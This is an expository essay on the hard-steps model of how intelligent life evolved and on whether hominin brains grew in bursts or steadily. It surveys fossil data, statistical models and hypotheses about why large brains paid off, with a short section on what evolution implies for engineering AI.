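The time Earth has left before it becomes uninhabitable also limits how many hard steps there can have been. In this model, the chance of finishing n steps by a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. With seven steps, only about a fifth of the planets that ever produce intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. With a hundred, the share would be about three in ten billion, because observers would almost always appear when their planet was very close to becoming uninhabitable.

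### From ape to human

The human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago. If there were four hard steps in 5.6 billion years, the chance that any particular one took less than six million years is about 0.4%. Yudkowsky concludes that the interval from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short to plausibly contain a hard step. He considers a hard step improbable even in the roughly fifty million years since our ancestors were about as intelligent as mice, for which the same calculation gives a chance of about 3.5%.

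Shulman and Bostrom reach a weaker conclusion, that *at most one* hard step has happened since the split from chimpanzees. Their conclusion is weaker because they count the wait for a hard step from when the step first becomes possible, which could be long before the lineage that eventually takes it exists. Even after a long wait, the step itself can happen quickly.

If many kinds of large-brained animal could have evolved toolmaking and language, but only through an extremely unlikely set of changes, hundreds of millions of years might have passed before those changes happened in an African ape. People would find themselves living soon after the changes, since nobody existed earlier to ask about them. One such hard step in the last six million years would therefore be unsurprising, but two would be surprising.

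Watson, for example, counts the appearance of humans as a hard step because he sees no fundamental reason why a species capable of technology could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. Yudkowsky's stronger conclusion holds only if the change had to start from something very like an ape. That seems plausible for the route our ancestors took, but it is hard to know whether elephants or crows could have taken a different one. The lack of a second technological species does not settle the question either, because humans took over the niche and may have driven their closest rivals to extinction.

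### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that the model is needed. They compared eight published lists of proposed hard steps. The lists differ considerably, but all include the origin of life and the origin of humans. Supporters of the model usually choose events that seem to have happened only once, and treat this as a sign that the events were improbable.

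Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for why an event might look unique. One is that later extinctions may have removed the evidence that it happened more than once. For example, the ancestors of plants acquired their chloroplasts from bacteria over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that nothing similar had happened since. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic bacteria only about 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out in the distant past, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have recognised them as another case.

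The first lineage to make a change may also prevent others from making it. Once one kind of organism has filled a niche, a newcomer that is still poorly adapted to it has little chance of competing. A change could therefore be quite likely to evolve once but very unlikely to evolve again.

The late arrival of humans might not require luck either. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably held that much oxygen only for about the last 400 million years, so humans could not have lived on Earth for the first 91% of its history. The lack of oxygen is a good reason for our arrival to have been greatly delayed, though Carter had said it was hard to think of any particular reason.

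But if a technological species was easy to evolve once the air was breathable, oxygen does not explain why it took another 400 million years. Mills and colleagues list other conditions that changed over Earth's history, including temperature and nutrient supply, and evolving a large brain from a fish takes time even without bad luck. They claim to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have disproved it.

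Watson accepts that the environment caused long delays and adds them to his model. With 1.5 billion years of delay, the best estimate falls from four hard steps to between two and three, one of which is the appearance of humans. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply on Hanson's blog to Mills and colleagues, argues that roughly three to nine hard steps explain most of the facts reasonably well, and that fewer would be enough if delays took up part of the time.

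Astronomers may be able to test these views. Watson considers the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis a likely hard step, so he expects astronomers will almost certainly not find planets with atmospheres like Earth's today. If there are no hard steps, most planets where life begins should develop such atmospheres, provided they stay habitable long enough. Oxygen together with methane would be much stronger evidence than oxygen alone, which would not settle the question because it can form without life.

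### From evolution to engineering

Shulman and Bostrom distinguished two ways of arguing from evolution to AI. One is that engineers could rerun evolution on computers. They estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed about 10¹⁶. Engineers could skip a lot of this computation, since much of natural selection was unrelated to intelligence, as in the contest between immune systems and parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, so they doubted that the argument succeeds.

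The other, more general argument is that if evolution found human intelligence without enormous luck, the problem cannot be extremely hard, and engineers should eventually solve it. The biological evidence gives this some support. Clever animals evolved several times from ancestors with simple nervous systems, and there is room for few hard steps since then. If engineers can reproduce what early nervous systems did, they probably do not face a long series of further steps that were each extremely unlikely to evolve, though they could still face one. Evolution on Earth never went beyond human intelligence, so it provides no comparable evidence about how hard further progress would be.

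The argument also assumes that engineers can find what evolution found. The history of life cannot establish this, but Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect it. Natural selection has to improve an animal through small changes that are each immediately useful, while an engineer can plan a whole design in advance. Evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, because a partly formed wheel is of little use to an animal. People find wheels easy to make, so engineers might have no trouble with a step that delayed evolution for a billion years.

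## Did human ancestors' brains grow in steps or steadily?

If at most one hard step separates apes from humans, ordinary natural selection could have produced most of the growth in hominin brains. Once a species reaches its equilibrium brain size, selection won't favor a larger brain until the benefits or drawbacks change. Steady growth would therefore suggest that they kept changing for millions of years, while long pauses between bursts would suggest that they changed only occasionally.

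Tattersall and colleagues give these average endocranial volumes and approximate dates:

| Group | When it lived (years ago) | Mean (cm³) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus*, Chad | 7 million | 365 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | over 2 million to 1.5 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster*, Kenya | 2.0–1.5 million | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus*, Java and China | 1.3 million to 110,000 | 959 | 15 |
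| *Homo heidelbergensis*, Africa and Europe | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 or earlier to 40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | before 12,000 | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | present | 1,330 | over 500 |
| *Homo naledi* | 300,000 | 512 | 2 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000 | 426 | 1 |

Brain size varies a lot around these averages. Ekström, Gärdenfors and colleagues (2025), in *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins*, put the range for living chimpanzees at 282 to 557 cm³, so the largest chimpanzee brains overlap in size with the smallest *Homo habilis* brains. They also write that hominin brains grew fourfold in the last two million years, but by the averages above, fourfold growth took seven million years, and growth since *Homo habilis* was about two and a half times.

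Later hominins mostly had larger brains, but this could have come about in several ways. Growth may have been continuous or come in bursts. Brains may have grown within each species, or larger-brained species may have replaced smaller-brained ones that hardly changed. Growth may also have sped up. Settling one of these issues does not settle the others, since brains could grow in bursts within a single species, without any replacement.

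### Bursts and pauses

*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils covering 3.2 million years. Gingerich left out the heavy-jawed australopiths, a side branch, and did not sort the remaining skulls into species. Dates for fossils of this age are typically uncertain by about 100,000 years, so he averaged all the skulls within each 100,000-year interval.

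He then looked at how the difference between two averages depends on the time between them. If brains grow steadily, doubling the time doubles the difference. If brain size wanders at random, doubling the time multiplies the difference by only about 1.4, because increases and decreases partly cancel. In stasis, where brain size fluctuates around a stable value, the difference doesn't grow with time.

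The series fell into four phases. Brain size changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until 700,000 years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. The boundaries are uncertain. The first period of growth could have begun as early as 2.3 million years ago or as late as 1.7 million.

The result also depends on the width of the intervals. Gingerich chose 100,000 years, which is reasonable because it matches the dating error. When he used 50,000-year intervals, he could no longer distinguish the two growth phases from random change. With 200,000-year intervals, the growth phases still looked directional, but the two pauses looked random. A single straight line fitted to all the skulls (on a logarithmic scale) gives steady growth of about 52% per million years.

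The upturn around two million years ago is the best supported of these changes, because researchers using other methods find it too. In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues looked for dates when the rate of growth changed and found one about 2.1 million years ago. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, compared brain size with body size, using one data point per hominin species. The australopiths fell close to a trend fitted to living primates. When *Homo* appeared about 2.5 million years ago, brain size began to rise steeply without a matching rise in body size, which Dunbar calls a phase shift. One point per species is enough to show that *Homo* left the australopith trend, but not whether a species changed during its own existence.

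The pause after 1.5 million years ago is harder to interpret because the trend in brain size differed by region. Tattersall and colleagues find no consistent growth in Africa between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago. In Java, however, the average capacity of *Homo erectus* skulls rises from 917 cm³ at Sangiran (1.3 to 1.0 million years ago) to 986 cm³ at Sambungmacan (perhaps 500,000 years ago) and 1,148 cm³ at Ngandong (about 110,000 years ago). A series that pools Africa and Asia can therefore show growth or a pause depending on which skulls survive from each interval.

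### Growth within species, or replacement?

The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge argued that no hominin species had been shown to change gradually. According to *Through Time and Across Traits*, they attributed the trend towards larger brains to the success of some unchanging species over others.

Suppose, for example, that two species live side by side, one with an average brain size of 500 cm³ and the other with 800 cm³, for an overall average of 650. Their brains grow to 550 and 900, which raises the overall average to 725. Then the smaller-brained species dies out, and the average jumps to 900. Only 75 cm³ of the total 250 cm³ rise, or 30%, came from growth within species.

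Du and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of accounting to real fossils in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*. Growth within lineages made up 64% of the total increase if they divided the fossils into many species, and 88% if they divided them into fewer, because merging two species turns the difference between them into change within one species. The rest came from the appearance of larger-brained *Homo* and the disappearance of smaller-brained australopiths. Palaeontologists disagree about how many hominin species there were, so nobody can give a single correct figure, but growth within lineages was the larger part under both classifications.

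Puschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, collected 285 braincases covering about seven million years and modelled how brain size depended on date, body mass and ancestry. They separated the effect of a skull's date relative to its species' average from the effect of that average date. Within species, later skulls had larger braincases. Once they had accounted for body mass and ancestry, a species' average date did not help predict its brain size. They conclude that brains grew within species and that each new species began with roughly the brain size its ancestor had reached.

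Fossil dates are imprecise, experts disagree about which species some skulls belong to, and the family tree is uncertain, so the researchers ran each model on 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible trees. Their weakest data are the body masses. For 184 of the 285 braincases, they had no estimate from the same individual, so they drew a value at random from the range for that species, accounting for date and region where they had enough fossils. This makes a link between brain size and body mass within a species hard to detect, and they did not find one. However, the link is also weak in living primates, and another way of filling the gaps gave similar results.

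Tattersall and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that most increases coincided with the arrival of new species, such as the jump to *Homo heidelbergensis* around 600,000 years ago, and that competition between species is therefore a more plausible cause than competition within them. They also suspect that the fossils contain more species than anyone has recognised, which would make growth within species look more important than it was. That is a fair objection to all these estimates. But a larger-brained species still has to evolve from a smaller-brained one, and if two fossils are a hundred thousand years apart, an apparent jump between them could reflect growth over 4,000 generations that left no known skulls.

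### Did growth speed up?

Puschel and colleagues found that brains grew faster within later species. They grew slowly within *Australopithecus africanus*, faster within *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest within Neanderthals. They could draw separate trends only for the eight species with more than ten skulls, and the correlation between a species' date and its rate of growth was 0.74.

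A rough calculation from the averages in the table gives a similar picture, at least at first. It uses the middle of each group's dates, and 30,000 years ago for Ice Age *Homo sapiens*. Per million years, brain size grew by about 6% from *Sahelanthropus* to *Australopithecus afarensis*, about 20% from there to *Homo habilis*, about 65% from *Homo habilis* to *Homo heidelbergensis*, and about 70% from there to Ice Age *Homo sapiens*. These groups may not be direct ancestors and descendants, and the dates are approximate, so the small difference between the last two figures means little.

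In cubic centimetres, the same four rates are about 20, 100, 440 and 740 per million years. Growth therefore accelerated right up to the Ice Age in absolute terms, but in percentage terms it accelerated a lot around the origin of *Homo* and perhaps not at all later. Biologists usually prefer percentages, because 50 cm³ is a much bigger change to an australopith's brain than to a Neanderthal's.

### The case for drift and stasis

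Steady growth is usually taken as a sign that selection favoured larger brains throughout. Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, tested that assumption on 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls. They used the positions of fixed points on the outside of each skull to measure its size and the main ways skull shape varied. They sorted the skulls into eight groups by species and date, and followed one line to modern humans and another to Neanderthals.

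For each line they compared six models of evolution: gradual directional selection, a random walk (in which each change is as likely to go up as down), a stricter and a looser version of stasis, movement towards an optimum, and punctuated equilibrium (long stasis interrupted by rapid change). They scored the models with Akaike weights, which add up to 1. A model gets a higher weight for fitting the data better and a lower weight for each extra adjustable parameter.

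In the line leading to modern humans, the braincase changed shape mainly by becoming higher and broader. The random walk got a weight of 0.961 for this change and directional selection got 0.036. For braincase size, stasis got 0.835 and the random walk 0.163. In the Neanderthal line, the strict version of stasis got 0.883 for size.

The last result is hard to take literally. Average brain volume more than doubled between *Homo habilis* and the Neanderthals, so the braincase did not stay the same. There were probably too few groups to tell the models apart. The Neanderthal line has only five groups, and the first, early *Homo*, consists of two skulls. When Hubbe and Harvati left out early *Homo*, or merged early and late Neanderthals, the best-supported models became movement towards an optimum and punctuated equilibrium. Either change leaves only four groups, and a model with several adjustable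 parameters can fit four points very closely even if it is wrong.

The line to modern humans has six groups, with five changes between them. Five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16, so five increases in a row are only modest evidence of a consistent push, and the penalty for complexity can easily outweigh that evidence. Hubbe and Harvati point out that directional selection fitted the main trends better before they applied the penalty. They accept that selection could have acted in short episodes that are impossible to detect with so few groups.

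Unlike the other researchers, they also measured braincase size from points on the outside of the skull. By this measure, braincase size peaked in *Homo heidelbergensis* and then fell in *Homo sapiens*, but by volume, Ice Age *Homo sapiens* had brains 22% larger than *Homo heidelbergensis*. Points on the outside partly reflect bony features such as heavy brow ridges, and Hubbe and Harvati recommend repeating the test with measurements from the inside.

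Much of the disagreement comes from method. Gingerich studied absolute brain volume, Puschel and colleagues studied volume relative to body mass, and Hubbe and Harvati studied the outside of the skull. Puschel and colleagues also let growth rates differ between species, while Hubbe and Harvati assumed that a single process applied to the whole lineage for over two million years. If growth came in bursts separated by pauses, a model of steady directional selection would fit the data poorly even if selection had caused every burst.

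### How slow was the growth?

The tripling of hominin brains took about four million years, or 160,000 generations of 25 years. If the average brain grew by the same fraction r in every generation, then

(1 + r)^160,000 = 3,

which gives r ≈ ln 3/160,000 ≈ 0.0000069, or about 0.0007% a generation. For an australopith with a 450 cm³ brain, that is about three cubic millimetres, roughly the volume of a sesame seed.

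Selection can work much faster than this. In the breeding experiment, each line of guppies initially changed by about 2% a generation, some 3,000 times the hominin rate. Gingerich also compares hominins with 814 field measurements of change in living populations. The median change was 0.15 standard deviations per generation. One standard deviation of human brain size is about 10%, so a tripling is about 11 standard deviations. At the median rate, always in the same direction, a tripling would take 73 generations, or less than 2,000 years.

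A living population can change quickly from year to year and still end up where it started, because larger animals may do better in one decade and smaller ones in the next. Gingerich estimates that hominin brain size also changed quickly, by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next. This estimate is less secure than the long-term average, because he extrapolated it from fossils that are hundreds or thousands of generations apart. For many dates he has only one or two skulls, so some of the apparent change is just variation between individuals.

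Very weak selection could produce growth of 0.0007% a generation. If children inherit half of their parents' deviation from the average brain size, it would be enough for the smallest-brained individual in about 30,000 to have no offspring in each generation. Selection is unlikely to have stayed this weak and this consistent for 160,000 generations. More plausibly, it usually kept brains near an equilibrium by working against both larger and smaller ones, and sometimes favoured larger brains much more strongly. Du and colleagues compared the growth within lineages with a model of change from generation to generation, and similarly suggest that short episodes of directional selection alternated with stasis or drift, too quickly for the known fossils to show.

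The equilibrium brain size could also have risen gradually, for example because food slowly became easier to get, with actual brain size close behind. We can't tell from the average growth rate whether this happened or brains grew in a series of bursts.

Chance deserves a calculation too. In a population with N breeding individuals, random drift over t generations typically moves the average of a trait by

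√(h²t/N)

standard deviations, where h² is the inherited share of the variation. With h² = 0.5, t = 160,000 and N = 10,000, a figure that geneticists often use for human ancestors, this comes to 2.8 standard deviations in either direction. The actual growth was about 11. With only 1,000 breeding individuals, drift would typically reach 8.9, so the amount of growth does not rule out drift in a very small population. But the formula assumes that brain size makes no difference to fitness, which is unlikely for such a costly organ.

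The slow pace is therefore decent evidence that hominins spent most of their time near an equilibrium. It does not show that larger brains brought little benefit, since increasing drawbacks alone can stop brain growth. It also does not show how quickly selection *could* have tripled the brain, since even the guppies' fast response seems to have slowed after three generations.

### Small-brained relatives and large-brained Neanderthals

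Some hominins kept small brains until quite recently. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago, when other hominins had brains more than twice as large. Tattersall and colleagues think that *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* most probably inherited their small brains from small-brained ancestors, and that neither belongs in the genus *Homo*.

*Homo floresiensis* may instead have descended from *Homo erectus* and become smaller on its island. If its ancestors' brains were the size of those of early *Homo erectus* from Java, its brain shrank by more than half. Besides bats, *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* lists birds, elephants and hippopotamuses among the animals whose brains have shrunk, and attributes some of these reductions to dwarfing on islands. Whether these two hominins' brains shrank or never grew, a larger brain was evidently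 not always worth having.

Leaving the two species out can also exaggerate the trend. Gingerich excluded them because they clearly lie outside the broad lineage leading to modern humans. That makes sense for tracing our own ancestry, but anyone who picks the lineage that ended with the largest brains will find a lot of growth in it. Puschel and colleagues included both species and checked that their result did not depend on them.

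Very large brains evolved in Neanderthals as well as in our own species. Hominins at Sima de los Huesos in Spain, who were probably close to the ancestors of Neanderthals, had brains averaging 1,233 cm³ about 450,000 years ago. Ten late Neanderthals average 1,567 cm³, slightly more than Ice Age *Homo sapiens*. Tattersall and colleagues regard the two species' brains as effectively the same size, probably even relative to their bodies. But Neanderthals kept the long, low braincase of their ancestors, while ours became rounder, so brains of similar volume may have been organised differently.

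Tattersall and colleagues count at least three lineages of *Homo*, in Africa, Europe and Asia, in which brains grew larger separately, and infer that the growth had the same kind of cause in each. This is weak evidence against pure chance, because there are only three lineages and they were not fully separate.

Brains in our own line may have stopped growing earlier than the averages suggest. Two skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, have volumes of 1,375 and 1,467 cm³, both above today's average. Many researchers consider them early *Homo sapiens*, though Tattersall and colleagues do not. A skull from Herto in Ethiopia, about 160,000 years old, has a volume of about 1,450 cm³. Three skulls are too few to establish an average, but they are hard to reconcile with much later growth in our species. Gingerich's last phase of growth runs to 10,000 years ago, but he pooled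 skulls without separating species, so part of that growth may have occurred in other populations.

### Have human brains shrunk?

The present average of 1,330 cm³ is 11% below the Ice Age average of 1,499 cm³. Tattersall and colleagues give 12.7%, which is the difference divided by the present average. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* reports a decrease of about 10%, or 100 to 150 cm³, within the last 10,000 years.

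Researchers disagree about when human brains shrank, and about whether they shrank at all. DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that the decrease took place within about the last 3,000 years. They suggested that people in complex societies needed less brain tissue because they could rely on knowledge held by the group. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decrease.

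The Ice Age average comes from only 29 skulls. With a standard deviation of about 150 cm³, the average of 29 random skulls would typically be off by about 28 cm³, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap of 169 cm³. But fossils are not a random sample. If the collection includes more men than women, or if most of the skulls came from regions where people were large, the average would be too high, and the 28 cm³ estimate does not account for that kind of error.

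Mixing methods can also create a false decrease. Gingerich cites a study of 906 modern brains that weighed an average of 1,306 g, equivalent to 1,244 cm³ of tissue. A braincase also contains fluid and membranes, so Dunbar subtracts 5.9% from its volume to estimate brain size. By the same correction, the 906 brains would have come from braincases averaging about 1,320 cm³, close to the modern average in the table. Comparing weighed modern brains directly with fossil braincases would therefore show a 6% decrease even if brain size had not changed.

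If brains did shrink, smaller bodies might explain part of the decrease. According to *Shrunken Social Brains?*, brains shrank more than expected from the reduction in body size. In Dunbar's comparison, however, living people have larger brains relative to their bodies than fossil *Homo sapiens* did, because bodies shrank so much. Both findings can't be right if they use the same measure of relative brain size, and fossil body masses are too uncertain to settle the disagreement easily.

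Tattersall and colleagues suggest that language and symbolic thought let people think better with less brain tissue. They date the change to symbolic thought to around 100,000 years ago, but Ice Age people who lived long afterwards still had the largest average brains in the table. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles note that the measured decrease happened less than 10,000 years ago. The explanation therefore requires a delay of some 90,000 years before symbolic thought visibly affected brain size.

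Even a real decrease need not mean that people became much less intelligent. A 10% fall in brain size is about one standard deviation. If the correlation of 0.3 between brain size and IQ among living people were entirely causal and applied across time, IQ would have fallen by about 0.3 standard deviations, or four to five points. Better wiring could have made up for that.

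## What made larger brains worth their cost in the human line?

Human brains had roughly tripled in size by 10,000 years ago, whatever has happened to them since. Researchers usually assume that larger brains kept becoming more useful to hominins or easier to sustain. They have proposed four main reasons for the growth: food was hard to get, rivals were clever, there was more to learn from other people, and clever individuals attracted more mates.

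### Food, rivals, knowledge and mates

The ecological explanation is that larger brains helped hominins find and process food. Chambers, Heldstab and O’Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that diet consistently predicted brain size in primates, and that home range size predicted it in carnivores. Primates that travel further each day also have larger brains, according to *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions*. But many animals search widely for food without evolving anything like a human brain, so the explanation still has to identify what was different about hominins.

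The social explanation is that the hardest problems came from other members of the species. If rivals get better at deceiving you, you need a better brain just to keep up. Dunbar argues that primates exposed to predators protected themselves by living in larger groups, and that coordinating a larger group took a larger brain. He thinks a diet with more fruit supplied the energy for brain growth but did not cause it.

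Brain size tends to rise with group size among primates, but the evidence is mixed. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2023), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, estimated that doubling a primate's group size is associated with a 2.7% smaller brain. Two other studies found no link, but Dunbar argues that they tested what limits brain size rather than what selects for it. In birds, Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, compared 1,886 species and found social effects that contradicted the idea that social life favors larger brains.

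In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues propose that brains grew because larger ones could store more useful knowledge, whether animals discovered it themselves or copied it from others. They simulated 50 groups of animals for 200,000 generations. In the simulation, an animal's risk of dying before it reproduces rises with the square of its brain size. Without any knowledge, the risk is 25% at brain size 50 and 100% at size 100. Knowledge reduces the risk, but an animal can't know more than its brain can hold.

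Brain growth often stalls in this simulation because a larger brain is useless without more knowledge to store. Accurate copying can change that by preserving knowledge across generations. If each generation keeps 90% of what its parents knew and discovers nothing new, about 35% is left after ten generations, but if it keeps 99%, about 90% is left. Once knowledge accumulates, larger brains become worthwhile and can hold still more of it. The added knowledge also supports larger groups, which provide more people to copy.

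This feedback starts only under narrow conditions, which could explain why brains grew so much in our lineage and not in others. The simulation also reproduces correlations between brain size, group size, social learning and the length of youth. This is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction would be, because researchers had already measured these correlations and other explanations predict some of them too.

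Sexual selection, which works through competition for mates, may also have favored larger brains. Muthukrishna and colleagues describe a simulation by Sergey Gavrilets and Aaron Vose in which males with larger brains learned better strategies for winning females. Such competition could make brains larger than practical needs require, because a male's success depends on being cleverer than his rivals. It doesn't directly explain why women have large brains, although the sexes presumably share most of the relevant genes. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' own simulation, brains grew quickly at first when the most knowledgeable individuals had most of the offspring. But this also reduced variation between individuals, which left less to gain from copying, and populations were more likely to go extinct.

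However useful a larger brain was, mothers had to be able to raise large-brained children. *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* (Aiello, 2025) describes an estimate by Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik that hominins living like great apes would have bred too slowly to survive once their brains exceeded about 600–700 cm³, roughly the size of a *Homo habilis* brain. Chimpanzees give birth about every five and a half years, and human hunter-gatherers about every three. Aiello calculates that a *Homo erectus* mother would have used two-thirds more energy per child on the chimpanzee schedule than on the human one. But shorter gaps between births leave a mother with several dependent children at once, so she needs other people to bring food. Sharing food may therefore have allowed mothers to raise larger-brained children without making larger brains any more useful.

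### Why comparing species does not settle it

If species with larger brains live in larger groups, group life may have favoured larger brains, or brains may have grown for another reason and then allowed animals to live in larger groups. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles make the same point about changeable environments, where clever animals may simply survive better. They add that the causes of brain growth may differ between lineages, so even a correct explanation of lemur brains might not apply to ours.

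Dunbar also points out that pooling species from different families can obscure how brain size relates to group size. Suppose one family of monkeys has two species, with groups of 20 and 40 and brains of 50 g and 60 g. Another family has groups of 5 and 10 and brains of 90 g and 100 g. Within each family, the species with larger groups has the larger brain. But a single line fitted through all four species slopes downwards, as if larger groups went with smaller brains.

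McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, compares the problem to understanding the design of racing cars. Measuring how engine size varies with a car's weight and shape would explain little about the design, because all of these features depend on each other. An engineer would use physics to work out which combination wins races, and McElreath wants biologists to take a similar approach to brains.

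### A brain on an energy budget

González-Forero and Gardner (2018) built a model of this kind in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*. It follows a female from birth and calculates how she should divide her energy as she grows. González-Forero (2024) extended it in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* to show how brains change over evolutionary time.

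A female's body consists of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. The energy she uses at rest is

R = K × E × M^β,

where M is her body mass, K and β are constants, and E is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how efficiently she gets energy from her surroundings. She spends part of R on maintaining the tissue she already has. A kilogram of brain takes 313 megajoules a year to maintain, about ten times as much as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. Whatever is left goes into growth, and her genes determine how much of it each tissue gets at each age.

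Half of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, which the model measures in terabytes. Remembering a terabyte takes 50 megajoules a year. As she learns more, she spends more of this energy on remembering, and learning stops when nothing is left over for it. At that point, each kilogram of brain supports

0.5 × 313/50 ≈ 3.1 terabytes,

so an adult brain of 1.28 kg holds about 4.

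In this model, adult skill is proportional to brain size, so if skill stands for intelligence, the cognitive return on a larger brain doesn't diminish. This follows from the assumption that every terabyte takes the same energy to remember, however many the brain already holds, so it isn't a finding about real brains.

Returns diminish at the next step, when skill turns into energy. The model gives the female a competence c that rises with her skill and sets it against a difficulty d. Ignoring help from her mother, her efficiency is

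E = c/(c + d).

González-Forero and Gardner tried two formulas for competence. In the weakly diminishing version, c = exp(0.6s), where s is skill, which starts at 0 at birth. In the strongly diminishing version, c is a power of s, and s starts at 1. The table uses d = 1.15. It also uses 0.6 as the power so that the curves are easy to compare.

| Skill gained since birth (terabytes) | Efficiency, weakly diminishing | Efficiency, strongly diminishing |
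|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 1 | 61% | 57% |
| 2 | 74% | 63% |
| 3 | 84% | 67% |
| 4 | 91% | 70% |

The fourth terabyte still adds about 7 percentage points in the weakly diminishing column, compared with about 3 in the strongly diminishing one.

A female's number of offspring is proportional to her reproductive tissue. The researchers introduced rare mutants that divided their energy differently and let the successful ones replace the rest, until no mutant could do better. A female who grows a large brain early has less energy left for the rest of her body and for reproduction, so the brain must later help her gain enough energy to make up for this.

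### Which conditions produce which hominins

Females in the model get their energy from four kinds of challenge. In an ecological challenge, a female faces nature alone, for example when she looks for food. In a cooperative one, she and a partner of the same age face nature together. She can also compete against another individual, or join a partner to compete against another pair.

Competition between individuals is a poor way to produce human brains. When one individual competes against another, the difficulty d is the rival's competence, so if everyone is equally skilled, c = d and E is 50%, however clever they all become. Everyone has to maintain a more demanding brain without getting more energy from the contests. In some runs, competition produced large brains but bodies that were too small. In others, the contest got so hard that females stopped investing in brains and bodies and reproduced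 early instead.

Cooperation reduces brain size, because a female can rely on her partner's skill. In the version of cooperation that fits *Homo sapiens* best, two partners with skills x and y have a joint skill of √(xy). If one partner doubles her skill, their joint skill rises by only 41%, and she alone supplies the energy for the larger brain.

This need not contradict the cultural brain hypothesis, in which depending on other people leads to larger brains. Relying on a partner who knows which mushrooms are poisonous is different from learning it from her. If you learn it, you have to remember it, which takes brain tissue.

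González-Forero and Gardner looked for the mix of challenges that gave the right adult brain and body size for each hominin in their model. The best mix for *Homo sapiens* was about 60% ecological, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups, with practically no competition between individuals. It gave a brain of 1.28 kg, very close to the average for women. The best mix for Neanderthals was 80% ecological and 20% cooperative. Their brains are larger in the model because they had to solve more problems alone.

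In the model, learning has diminishing returns in every hominin, and how quickly they diminish matters as much to brain size as the mix of challenges. *Homo heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* needed weakly diminishing returns, while *Homo habilis*, *Homo ergaster* and *Homo erectus* fitted strongly diminishing ones. With ecological challenges alone, strongly diminishing returns produced brains about the size of a late *Homo erectus* brain, and weakly diminishing returns produced brains about the size of a Neanderthal's.

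González-Forero and Gardner suggest that returns began to diminish more slowly because of cumulative culture. A forager who has to discover everything herself soon learns the most useful things she can find out, and then her progress slows. If her community has accumulated knowledge over many generations, she can keep learning useful skills, such as how to make a better spear or remove the poison from a root.

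The timing roughly fits a cultural explanation. The model places the change after *Homo erectus* and before *Homo heidelbergensis*. According to González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, studies of stone tools suggest that cumulative culture began in the Middle Pleistocene, around the time of *Homo heidelbergensis*. But with six species in order, the change could fall in only five places, so a match by luck is not very unlikely. The model also doesn't include culture itself, only a curve that culture might explain, and McElreath calls the connection speculative.

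### Brains as a by-product

González-Forero followed the model's evolution step by step and found that selection acted directly only on reproductive tissue, never on brain size. The model defines this tissue as ovarian follicles that are nearly ready to release an egg. Everyone in the model has the same chance of surviving each year, and fertility depends directly only on these follicles. Two females with the same amount of this tissue at every age therefore have the same fitness, even if one has a much larger brain.

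Brains still evolve to be larger in González-Forero's model because mutations that put more energy into the brain also tend to increase the number of ovarian follicles later in life. He describes this as a genetic correlation that arises as the body develops. Without it, brain size in the model would not evolve. He concludes that ecology and culture enlarged the brain by changing how bodies develop, not by making selection favour larger brains directly.

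González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain in this model a "spandrel". Gould and the biologist Richard Lewontin borrowed the term from architecture to describe a trait that evolves as a by-product of selection for something else.

The large brain is a by-product in this model only in a weak sense. A larger brain brings more skill, more skill brings more energy, and more energy allows more follicles, which most people would call a reward for having a larger brain. The redness of blood is a by-product in a stronger sense, because it comes from the colour of haemoglobin and does nothing for us. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles accept that the brains in their model are useful. Selection is also essential to the result. When González-Forero generated a million random sets of genes under the *Homo sapiens* conditions without letting them evolve, none of them developed a hominin-sized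 brain.

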